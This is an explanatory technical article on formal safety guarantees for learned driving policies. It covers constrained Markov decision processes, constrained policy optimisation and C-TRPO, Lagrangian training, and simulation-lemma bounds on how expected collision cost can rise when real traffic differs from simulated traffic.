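# Formal safety guarantees for learned driving policies when traffic differs from training

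## What does it mean to limit a driving policy's expected safety cost?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. Researchers usually train driving programs this way in a simulator, where a crash injures nobody. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described training mostly or entirely in simulation as typical across the field. Scoring a car on progress alone does not keep it from hitting things, so one branch of the subject, constrained reinforcement learning, adds a limit on the harm the program may cause on average. The formal guarantees are theorems that bound how far that average can rise when something changes. For a car, the change that matters most is the move from simulated traffic to real traffic.

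Suppose a driving program learns to merge onto a motorway in a simulator. Its car starts on the slip road and has to join the nearest lane before the slip road ends, while vehicles in that lane brake, hold their speed or close the gap. After many thousands of practice merges, engineers copy the program into a real car, where it meets human drivers who may behave differently from the simulated ones.

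### The merge as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the car takes an action a in the current state s, and the scene moves to a new state s′. The state includes everything that affects what happens next: the car's position and speed, the length of slip road left, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The action is some combination of steering, braking and acceleration. The policy π is the learned rule that maps the car's observations to actions.

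The dynamics, written P, are the probabilities of each possible next state of the scene, given the present state and the car's action. P includes the behaviour of other road users, such as whether a lorry makes room when the car signals, and the policy can only respond to that behaviour. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. This is an idealisation, since measured speeds do not reveal whether a lorry driver intends to yield.

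*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents the ADV-0 training method, gives an example of what researchers use for these terms. Its simulator advances in 0.1-second steps. The policy receives the car's speed, steering and heading, directions along its route, and readings from a simulated 30-beam laser range sensor that reaches 50 metres. It outputs steering, throttle and brake.

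Two numbers come out of every step. The reward R measures how well the task is going, for instance how far the car has advanced. The safety cost C measures harm, and in the simplest version it is 1 when a collision happens and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes each later step count a little less. Adding up the discounted costs of one drive and averaging over many drives gives the expected cumulative cost:

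J_C(π, P) = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ C(s₁, a₁) + γ² C(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The E stands for the average over starting situations, any randomness in the policy and everything the traffic might do. The same sum with R in place of C gives the expected cumulative reward, J(π, P). Both π and P appear in the brackets because the cost depends on both. For example, a policy that merges safely among patient drivers may have a much higher J_C among impatient ones.

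J_C is close to a collision probability, but it gives later collisions less weight. The ADV-0 experiments use γ = 0.99 with ten steps a second, so a collision five seconds into the drive counts as 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, and one after nine seconds counts as about 0.40. If 2% of merges end in a collision, always at the five-second mark, J_C is about 0.012. The weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, the equivalent of ten seconds of driving at full weight.

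A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts a ceiling on this quantity:

maximise J(π, P) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π, P) ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem for any number of costs, each with its own limit, so an engineer could cap collisions and forced hard braking separately. Ray and colleagues proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safety during training. It remains a common choice in driving research. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, name the CMDP as a representative formulation but warn that objectives built on averages can overlook rare catastrophes.

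The formulation does not require the limit d to be small. The ADV-0 experiments set it at 0.3 for one constrained algorithm and 0.4 for another, with a cost of 1 for a safety violation. If a violation ends the drive, a limit of 0.3 allows violations in three out of ten drives, or more with discounting, because later violations then count for less. Such values may suit research on difficult simulated scenes, but they would be unacceptable for driving on a slip road.

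### Why the limit stands apart from the reward

An alternative to a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the car hits something. Many driving projects do this, but the resulting scores often rank outcomes wrongly. The ADV-0 reward, for example, includes the distance gained along the route, a bonus of 10 for arriving and a deduction of 10 for a collision. Suppose distance is counted in metres and the merge is 100 metres long, and ignore discounting and a small bonus for speed. A successful merge then earns 110, a crash halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40, and staying parked earns 0, so crashing scores higher than staying parked.

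In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine published reward functions, one of them from a racing game. Seven gave a drive that crashes halfway a higher score than staying parked. The researchers also calculated the collision rate at which each function would score driving and not driving equally. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

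Designers could raise the collision penalty, but in the example it would have to be about 1.1 million, against a reward of 110 for success, for a policy that crashes in one merge out of 10,000 to score no better than a parked car. The car crashes constantly early in training, so it may learn never to move if the penalty is that large. Knox and colleagues think designers can avoid this by starting from a reasonably good policy or by raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted it by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory.

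A penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between progress and collisions without setting a collision level. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument for deep learning in general. In one of their examples, a search for the coefficient that would leave a neural network with half its parameters took seven full training runs. They also argue that stated limits help accountability, because raising a limit is a visible decision to accept more harm, whereas lowering a coefficient has the same effect but passes for routine tuning.

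Sometimes no coefficient works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, A and B, and as much of the rest as possible at a base it must pass through to get from one to the other. It receives a fixed reward for each visit to a place. If the reward is higher at A than at B, the best policy neglects B. If A and B have the same reward but the base has a higher one, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If A and B have the same reward and the base has a lower one, the agent stays in one region. If all three rewards are equal, every policy does equally well, including those that violate the requirement. In this example, constrained algorithms that adjust such weights during training may also fail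 to converge to an optimal policy.

Some penalty methods apply the deduction only when J_C exceeds d. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one such method, P3O, for which a sufficiently large finite coefficient provably gives the same solution as the constrained problem. According to *CSPO* (2026), only particular penalty shapes have that property, and the large coefficients they often need can make training noisy and the resulting behaviour too cautious. Because these methods keep d in the problem, they are ways of solving a CMDP, and the objections to folding safety into the reward do not apply to them.

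The decisive reason for a separate limit here is that a theorem about safety on the road needs a stated quantity to carry over from training. J_C ≤ d supplies one, unlike a blended score. Ramirez and colleagues concede, however, that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

People use "distribution shift" for almost any difference between training and deployment. For a merging car, three such differences need separate treatment.

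**The policy changes.** Each training update replaces the current policy π with a slightly different π′. The engineers have cost data from π and need to know J_C(π′, P) before they have driven with π′. The simulator's traffic rules don't change, so the probabilities in P stay the same for any given scene and action. A bolder policy will still meet different scenes, such as tighter gaps, because it steers itself into them. The bounds that Achiam and colleagues prove for their training algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, cover this case.

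The dynamics can change while the policy stays fixed. Suppose simulated drivers made room for the merging car nine times out of ten, but drivers on the real motorway do so only eight times out of ten. We then compare the policy's expected safety cost in the simulator, J_C(π, P), with its expected safety cost on the real road, J_C(π, P′), where P and P′ are the simulated and real dynamics. Training data from the simulator contain no direct evidence about P′, however many merges the car has practised.

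**The sensor input changes.** Spray from a lorry can scatter the laser beams, so that the car measures a 30-metre gap as 40 metres. The traffic and the program are the same as in training, but the car takes different actions in the same true situations, as if its policy had changed. This difference did not come from a training update, so a bound on policy updates does not limit it.

The guarantees examined here mostly concern the first two changes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* makes the same distinction, excluding methods that disturb a car's observations from its comparisons because ADV-0 alters how other vehicles behave. In real conditions, these changes can occur together, as when fog degrades the sensor and slows the traffic. The mix of starting situations may also differ, with more rush-hour merges than in training, but the bounds for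 changed dynamics assume that mix stays the same.

### Measuring the size of a change

To bound the effect of a change, we must first measure its size. Policies and dynamics both consist of probabilities, so we measure the change as a distance between probability distributions. Nearly all such bounds use one of two distance measures.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a list of separate outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a driver in the target lane either yields or does not. In the simulator, call it q, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. On the road, call it p, they are 0.8 and 0.2. Then

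TV(p, q) = ½ (|0.8 − 0.9| + |0.2 − 0.1|) = 0.1

TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It is useful here because the averages of a cost under p and q differ by at most TV if the cost always lies between 0 and 1.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms,

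KL(p‖q) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

In the other order, KL(q‖p) is about 0.037. KL divergence is asymmetric, so it matters which order a theorem uses, and the difference can be drastic. If 1% of real drivers accelerate to shut out a merging car and simulated drivers never do, the TV is only 0.01, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because something that happens on the road has zero probability in the simulator. KL(q‖p), from simulator to road, is about 0.01.

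Training algorithms tend to work with KL, while the proofs run most naturally in TV. Pinsker's inequality links them:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

In the yielding example, the right-hand side is √(0.044/2) ≈ 0.149, while the true TV is 0.1. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives about 0.135. Both values are valid upper bounds but exceed the true TV. Once KL reaches 2, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the inequality gives no information because TV cannot exceed 1.

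### What a certificate is

A certificate is a proved upper bound on expected cumulative cost that holds under stated assumptions. A test result, such as 12 collisions in 10,000 simulated merges, is an estimate of the car's collision rate in simulated traffic. A certificate can also cover traffic in which nobody has tested the car, provided its assumptions hold there. Because it bounds an average over drives, it does not guarantee the outcome of any single merge.

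*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* contains a theorem that it labels a worst-case safety certificate. If the policy keeps its expected cost at or below d in the traffic it trained against, then its expected cost in real traffic is at most d plus a margin, which grows with the KL divergence between two models of how other vehicles move. One of these models, the traffic prior, is learned from recorded driving, and the proof assumes that real traffic stays close to it. The paper calls this "a strong assumption" and limits the guarantee to events that the model treats as physically plausible. It is also hard to establish that the policy meets the limit d in training, because engineers can only estimate the expected cost J_C from a finite number of drives. A van reversing along a motorway's hard shoulder towards the merge point may well be outside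 anything in the recordings, and in that case the theorem does not bound the danger.

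## How does constrained policy optimisation keep cost near its limit?

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a policy through a series of small updates. Before each update, the algorithm uses the latest practice drives to predict how the expected cumulative cost will change, and it looks for an update that keeps the predicted cost at or below d. Earlier methods could converge to a policy within the limit, but CPO was the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee that every policy during training approximately stays within it. This guarantee, which also covers neural network policies, relies on a theorem that bounds the prediction error, because the updated policy has not yet been driven when the prediction is made.

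### Predicting cost from old drives

Suppose the current policy is π and a proposed update would turn it into π′. The simulator's dynamics stay the same, so the notation can drop P. An identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 gives the exact change in expected cost:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ], with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′

The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra cumulative cost expected if the car takes action a in state s and then follows the old policy π, compared with following π from the start. ρ_π′ is the distribution of states the car meets under π′, with later steps given less weight. The factor 1/(1 − γ) converts an average per step into a total per drive.

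In one scene from the merge, the gap is 20 metres, and the old policy enters it 10% of the time and waits 90% of the time. If entering has an expected cost of 0.05 and waiting has one of 0.01, the old policy's average is 0.014. Each action's cost advantage is its expected cost minus that average, which gives 0.036 for entering and −0.004 for waiting. If the new policy enters 20% of the time, its average cost advantage in this scene is 0.2 × 0.036 − 0.8 × 0.004 = 0.004. The update therefore adds 0.004 to the expected cost each time the car meets a 20-metre gap.

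Engineers can estimate how the new policy's choices affect cost from the old drives, which include examples of both entering and waiting. The new policy enters twice as often, so they count each recorded entry twice and each recorded wait 0.89 times. But the old drives don't show how often the new policy will meet 20-metre gaps, so ρ_π′ remains unknown until the new policy drives.

CPO uses the old policy's state distribution, ρ_π, in place of the new policy's, ρ_π′. This approximation is accurate to first order, so halving a small update cuts the error to roughly a quarter.

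### How wrong the prediction can be

Corollary 2 of Achiam and colleagues puts a ceiling on the true change in cost, using only the old policy's states:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) + (2γ ε_C / (1 − γ)) × TV(π′, π)[s] ], with s drawn from ρ_π and a from π′

The A_C term is the prediction from old drives, and the rest is an allowance for error. TV(π′, π)[s] is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state s, and it equals 0.1 at the 20-metre gap. ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, ignoring the sign, and would be 0.004 if the policies differed only at that gap.

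The allowance reflects how far the mix of states can drift. If their random draws are suitably matched, the two policies choose different actions at a given step with probability TV. Once they have, the rest of the drive may differ too, and it is worth up to 1/(1 − γ) steps at full weight, which gives one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The other factor comes from adding up costs over the whole drive.

Earlier bounds of this type used the largest TV in any state. The corollary instead averages TV over the states the old policy visits, which makes the bound tighter and lets engineers estimate the average from recorded drives. However, ε_C is still a maximum over all states, including ones that no practice drive has reached.

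### The guaranteed update and the practical one

A cautious use of the corollary requires the whole upper bound, including the allowance, to stay at or below d. Then, if the first policy is within the limit, every later one will be too. Subtracting a similar allowance from the reward objective also ensures that expected reward never falls. Achiam and colleagues did not use this version in practice because the allowance is so large when γ is near 1 that the policy would barely change.

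CPO drops the allowance and restricts the size of the update instead. Writing π_k for the policy after k updates, and A for the advantage in reward, it chooses the next policy π as follows:

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]
subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d
and average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

All three averages use states from the old drives. The last line defines a trust region, here the set of policies within an average KL divergence δ of the current one. CPO's trust region comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm without cost limits.

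Without the allowance, the new policy can exceed the limit. Proposition 2 says by how much:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

This follows from Corollary 2. The predicted cost is at most d by construction, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the average TV by √(δ/2). Multiplying that bound by 2γ ε_C / (1 − γ)² gives the margin by which the true cost can exceed d. The margin shrinks only with the square root of δ, so cutting δ to a quarter halves it. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If the current policy is within the limit, a corresponding result bounds how much expected reward can fall in one update.

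### One update, step by step

A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, so solving the problem above exactly is impractical. The algorithm approximates it:

1. It drives in the simulator with the current policy. The 2017 experiments recorded 50,000 or 100,000 time steps per update.
2. It estimates the current expected cost and the two kinds of advantage, with the help of neural networks that predict future reward and cost.
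3. It replaces reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes: maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and c is J_C(π_k) − d, which is negative when the policy is within its limit. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities.
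4. It solves this through the dual problem, which replaces the search over all the parameters with a search over two numbers. One, λ, is a price on using up the trust region, and the other, ν, is a price on cost. The step is x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ. Inverting H would be too expensive, so the conjugate gradient method approximates the products with H⁻¹.
5. It checks the step against the recorded drives, without the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and shrinks it until the estimated cost and KL divergence are acceptable. This is the line search.

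If no step in the trust region can bring the predicted cost down to the limit d, the algorithm takes a recovery step. This step does not use reward and moves in the direction that reduces cost fastest for a given KL divergence.

The update for a policy with two parameters can be worked out by hand. Suppose increasing the first parameter makes the car bolder about entering gaps, and increasing the second makes it faster on an empty slip road. Both raise the reward equally, so the reward gradient is g = (1, 1), but only the first raises the cost, so the cost gradient is b = (1, 0). The policy is 0.1 below its cost limit, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.02. The trust region is then a circle of radius √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2.

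Without a cost limit, the best step goes diagonally to the edge of the circle, at about (0.141, 0.141). This would raise the cost by 0.141, which is more than the 0.1 available. CPO therefore stops the first parameter at 0.1 and increases the second as far as the trust region allows, to √(0.04 − 0.01) ≈ 0.173. The predicted reward gain falls only from 0.283 to 0.273, because the extra speed makes up for most of the reward lost by driving less boldly.

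The corresponding prices are λ ≈ 5.77 and ν ≈ 0.42. For this one update, CPO behaves as if the designers had subtracted 0.42 times the cost from the reward. The price changes with the distance from the limit:

| Current cost | Step | Price ν | Predicted reward change | Predicted cost change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below the limit | (0.141, 0.141) | 0 | +0.283 | +0.141 |
| 0.1 below | (0.1, 0.173) | 0.42 | +0.273 | +0.1 |
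| At the limit | (0, 0.2) | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 above | (−0.1, 0.173) | 1.58 | +0.073 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 above | (−0.2, 0), recovery | none | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The recovery step in the last row still leaves the policy 0.1 above its limit, so getting back takes at least one more update.

Recovery can also lead an agent to avoid a situation when it should learn to act safely in it. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example with a cost limit of zero. The agent can enter a second state, where one action earns a reward and another incurs a cost. The best policy enters and takes the rewarding action. CPO starts with a policy that sometimes takes the costly action, so it goes into recovery, where it can reduce cost by entering less often. In this example, its updates never raise the probability of entering, even though entering is harmless once the agent has learned to take the rewarding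 action. A car trained this way might learn to avoid merging instead of learning to merge safely.

### Cost shaping

The approximations can introduce errors, so Achiam and colleagues also tightened the constraint by replacing the cost C with C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ is never negative. Expected C⁺ is at least as high as expected C, so keeping expected C⁺ within the limit d also keeps expected C within d.

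In the experiments, Δ was the probability, predicted by a small neural network, that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. Adding Δ also gives the algorithm an earlier signal. In the merge, a plain collision cost stays at zero until the car touches another vehicle, but C⁺ starts to rise while the car is still closing on a braking lorry. C⁺ is an upper bound on the plain cost even if the predictor is inaccurate, because Δ is never negative. However, a poor predictor can use up the allowance on harmless situations and make the car too cautious.

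### Lagrangian training and the 2017 experiments

The main alternative to CPO is Lagrangian, or primal-dual, training. It subtracts ν times the cost from the reward, as a fixed penalty would, but adjusts ν after each update:

ν_{k+1} = max(0, ν_k + α (J_C(π_k) − d))

The learning rate α sets how fast the penalty ν changes. Suppose α is 0.01, the limit d is 10 and a robot learns a behaviour with a cost of 30. Then ν rises by 0.2 per update, and if it must reach 2 to restrain the robot, the robot stays over the limit for about ten updates. A higher α shortens the delay but tends to make ν overshoot, leaving the robot too cautious. CPO avoids this delay because it recalculates ν from scratch at every update.

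In the *CSPO* experiments, a common Lagrangian algorithm called PPO-Lag took an average of 7 rounds of training to bring cost back under the limit in one navigation task and 12 in another, with 20,000 simulated steps per round. *CSPO* adds an immediate correction whenever the cost is too high, which reduced these averages to about 3 and 5 rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian training is not a hard safety filter, since the policy may exceed its limit while the multiplier is still adapting.

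Achiam and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots. In the Circle task, a robot earns the most reward by running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a safe strip narrower than the circle. In the Gather task, it collects apples and avoids bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, which did only the Circle task. TRPO, trained without a cost limit, exceeded the cost limits in these tasks, which shows that the limits restricted what the robots could do.

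CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, and almost exactly to it with the point mass. Lagrangian training usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it earlier in training. With the ant in the Circle task, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then spiked. Starting with a very high penalty of 1,000 kept the point mass within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Both methods used the same trust region and line search, so the comparison was fair in that important respect.

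Fixed penalties did even worse. In the Circle task, the ant robot incurred very high costs when the penalty coefficient was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

These results make CPO look slightly better than it is, because every combination except the point mass gathering apples was compared on the shaped cost C⁺, which CPO was controlling, rather than on the true cost. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO came close to satisfying the limit without shaping, and shaping almost completely corrected the remaining error.

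### What is proved and what the code delivers

Proposition 2 applies to a policy that solves the trust-region problem exactly, with true expected costs and advantages. The code estimates these from a finite batch of drives and solves a simplified problem. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that CPO lacks a theoretical analysis of the gap between the two problems. The proposition also does not cover the recovery steps that CPO takes when the simplified problem has no solution.

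The line search catches some errors, but it tests each step on the same drives used to compute it. If those drives happen to contain few near misses, the step and the check will be wrong in the same direction. OmniSafe, a library that implements the algorithm of Achiam and others, loosens the conditions further by accepting steps with an estimated KL divergence of up to 1.5 times the target. Even if every other assumption held, that would widen the margin in Proposition 2 by about 22%.

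Estimation errors can lead the algorithm to take unsafe steps. In experiments with the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to discount the cost advantages more heavily than the theory calls for, because the algorithm otherwise greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient.

Later tests found bigger violations than the 2017 paper did. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that CPO exceeded its limit in all four of its tasks, attributes this to approximation errors, and notes that Ray and colleagues had seen the same problem. The tests in *CSPO* used a cost limit of 25. CPO's final cost was well below that in tasks where a simulated ant (19.6) and humanoid (18.3) had to limit their speed. In two tasks where a simulated car had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, its final cost was 27.4 and 33.3. PPO-Lag finished closer to the limit there,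 at 26.8 and 25.8, even though CPO has the stronger theory.

Lowering the limit to zero does not solve the problem. Wagner and colleagues tried this on harder navigation tasks. With a point robot heading for a goal, CPO completed 86% of runs without a violation, but its average reward was negative. Its update directions suggested that it had spent much of its training in recovery. In Lagrangian training with a zero limit, the penalty can never come down because the cost can never fall below the limit. Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations that remained across methods partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates. Both problems would be worse for a car that seldom crashes, since most of its practice drives contain no cost.

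### C-TRPO: a trust region that contains only safe policies

In CPO, the cost limit has no effect on an update until the proposed step reaches it. The policy can therefore move straight towards the limit, and a small estimation error then takes it over. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) introduces constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), which changes the shape of the trust region so that the limit affects the step earlier.

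It measures the distance between policies as the KL divergence plus β times a barrier term, where β sets how cautious the algorithm is. If m is the remaining room below the limit and z is the predicted rise in cost, the barrier term in their experiments is

z − (m − z) ln( m / (m − z) )

The term is zero when the cost stays the same. It grows ever more steeply as z approaches m, and the algorithm treats it as infinite beyond m. The trust region therefore contains no policy with a predicted cost above the limit.

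In the two-parameter example, with β = 1 and 0.1 of room, the quadratic approximation makes a change in boldness count 11 times as much as before, while a change in speed counts the same. The circle becomes a narrow ellipse, and the best step is about (0.017, 0.191). C-TRPO therefore uses about a sixth of the remaining room in one update, whereas CPO used all of it, but C-TRPO's predicted reward gain is smaller, at 0.209 instead of 0.273.

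If the algorithm could calculate the distance exactly, a policy that started within its limit would never leave it. But the exact distance depends on the new policy's true expected cost, which is unknown until it drives. C-TRPO therefore uses the same prediction from old drives as CPO. Its worst-case bound also has the same form as CPO's, with δ reduced by β times the barrier term. In the example, this shrinks the error allowance by only about 4%, so the practical benefit comes mainly from aiming further below the limit.

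Milosevic and colleagues also prove that a policy's cost never exceeds its limit if the updates become infinitely small and follow exact gradients. The proof assumes a parameterisation that can represent every possible policy. Real training takes finite steps with noisy estimates, and the cost sometimes exceeds the limit. C-TRPO then works only on reducing cost until the cost falls to 80% of the limit, so that the policy does not stay right at the limit.

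Experiments compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs for each. The measure of safety during training was the amount by which expected cost exceeded its limit, summed over all updates. For an ant robot with a speed restriction, this total was 1,324 with CPO and 244 with C-TRPO, and the reward was almost the same. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the total was 1,142 with CPO and 105 with C-TRPO.

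C-TRPO helped less in the four navigation tasks, which are closer to driving. In one, where a simulated racing car had to circle, the total fell by about a third, from 2,247 with CPO to 1,466 with C-TRPO. In the other three it hardly changed. For example, it was 2,532 with CPO and 2,460 with C-TRPO when a point robot had to reach goals, and 6,067 with CPO and 6,300 with C-TRPO when a simulated car had to press buttons. In the button task, C-TRPO ended with a cost of 36.8, well above the benchmark's usual limit of 25. The tests in *CSPO* gave a similar figure, 34.8.

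Some of C-TRPO's improvement comes from its recovery rule, which also helped CPO when the researchers added it. Even without the rule, C-TRPO exceeded its limits less during training than CPO did with it. Adding noise to the cost estimates in the ant task increased violations, as expected for a method that uses those estimates to locate the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a simpler algorithm based on a related idea, but tests it only in small simulations and leaves theoretical guarantees to future work.

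### Why these bounds stop at the edge of the simulator

Better estimates and smaller steps would narrow the gap between CPO's theory and its code, but they would not extend the theory to different traffic. The proof of Corollary 2 compares the probabilities of each next state s′ under the new and old policies. Their difference in state s is

Σ_a P(s′|s, a) × (π′(a|s) − π(a|s))

The same P multiplies both policies. Its probabilities add up to 1 over all next states, so it drops out of the bound and only the difference between the policies remains. If the road has other dynamics, P′, the comparison gains a second term:

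Σ_a (P′(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a)) × π′(a|s)

This term depends on how drivers behave, and no choice of δ makes it smaller. In the earlier example, drivers make room nine times out of ten in the simulator and eight times out of ten on the road. If the car collides in a tenth of the merges where the other driver does not yield, its collision rate is 1% in the simulator and 2% on the road. The policy is the same in both places, so its KL divergence from itself is zero, and the increase in expected cost under Corollary 2 is also zero.

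## How can a cost bound carry over to different traffic?

A bound that covers the move from simulator to road has to keep the policy fixed and change the dynamics from P in the simulator to P′ on the road. The standard result of this kind is the simulation lemma. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 for programs that explore an unfamiliar environment with an imperfect model of it. ADV-0 applies the lemma to traffic, and its worst-case safety certificate depends on it.

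### Splicing simulated traffic onto real traffic

Let V(s) be the expected cumulative cost from state s onwards if the rest of the drive takes place in simulated traffic. Now imagine a drive in which the car meets real traffic for the first k steps and simulated traffic after that, and call its expected cumulative cost H_k. With k = 0 the whole drive is simulated, so H_0 = J_C(π, P). As k grows, H_k approaches J_C(π, P′), the cost of a drive that is real throughout. The gap between road and simulator is therefore a sum of small gaps:

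J_C(π, P′) − J_C(π, P) = (H_1 − H_0) + (H_2 − H_1) + (H_3 − H_2) + …

This is a telescoping sum. Each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain.

The drives behind H_k and H_{k+1} differ in a single transition, the one out of state s_k. It follows P in H_k and P′ in H_{k+1}. Afterwards both drives continue in simulated traffic from whatever state s′ the car has reached, at an expected cost of V(s′). So

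H_{k+1} − H_k = γ^{k+1} × E[ Σ_s′ (P′(s′|s_k, a_k) − P(s′|s_k, a_k)) × V(s′) ]

where s_k and a_k come from real drives. The ADV-0 proof reaches the same expression by algebra, following a telescoping lemma in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018).

So far, the formula is exact. In the merging example, where the chance that a driver makes room falls from 0.9 to 0.8, V is 0 after a driver makes room and 0.1 after a refusal, ignoring discounting. The formula gives (0.8 − 0.9) × 0 + (0.2 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.01, which equals the rise in the collision rate from 1% to 2% that Corollary 2 did not account for.

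### From one step to a whole drive

Nobody can compute this sum for a real road because P′ is unknown, so the lemma replaces each term with an upper bound. Going from P to P′ in a given situation shifts probability equal to their TV from some next states to others. This can raise the expected cost by at most TV times the difference between the highest and lowest V. In the example, this bound is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which equals the actual increase.

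The next substitution is the one that loosens the bound. V is unknown for most states, so the lemma replaces it with its largest possible value, C_max/(1 − γ), where C_max is the largest cost of a single step. With a cost of 1 per collision and γ = 0.99, this is 100 instead of 0.1, which is the discounted cost of colliding at every step forever. But if a collision ends the drive, V cannot exceed 1.

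The discount factors γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1 − γ), which gives the simulation lemma for costs:

J_C(π, P′) ≤ J_C(π, P) + (γ C_max / (1 − γ)²) × average TV(P′, P)

The average is over the situations the policy meets in real traffic, with later steps weighted less. The two factors of 1/(1 − γ) arise as in Corollary 2, except that the traffic, rather than the policy, causes the departure.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) and the ADV-0 proof both use the constant 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is twice the constant in the standard lemma given by Lobel and Parr. The larger constant comes from multiplying the maximum of V by the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is 2 × TV. Because V is never negative, half of that product is still a valid bound.

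*Reward-Free Curricula* also has a version of the bound that averages TV over simulated drives instead of real ones. The same splicing argument gives this version if the drive starts in simulated traffic and switches to real traffic. This version is convenient because engineers have plenty of simulated drives, but they still need to know P′ in the situations that come up in those drives.

Either way, the average depends on where the trained policy goes, and training can lead it into situations the simulator gets wrong. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They tested this on four simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. Policies trained in a conventionally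 fitted simulator failed in three of the original environments, while policies trained in a simulator corrected where its errors mattered most came close to the best possible reward in all four. A merging car could likewise learn to cut in sharply because simulated drivers always brake. Comparing simulated with recorded traffic would not reveal this error if the recordings contained few sharp cut-ins.

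### Counting the same departure twice

Lobel and Parr show that adding up the steps overstates the gap. Suppose TV is 0.05 at every step. The standard argument lets another 5% of drives depart from the simulation each time, so after 20 steps it has counted every drive, and it keeps counting. A drive that has already departed cannot do so again. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two sets of drives instead. At least 95% of it survives each step, so at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, is left after 20. For costs between 0 and 1, with TV now meaning the largest distance in any state, this gives

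J_C(π, P′) − J_C(π, P) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − TV))

The right-hand side never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible expected cost, while the standard bound can be far larger. The two bounds are nearly equal when TV is very small.

A two-state example proves that no smaller bound can hold under the same assumptions. In driving terms, the car starts in a state with zero cost, and in the simulator it stays there. On the road, each step carries a probability TV of moving the car into a state that adds a cost of 1 at every later step. The expected cost then equals the bound. A smaller bound would require a further assumption about the task, such as that a collision ends the drive.

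### A bound that needs real drives

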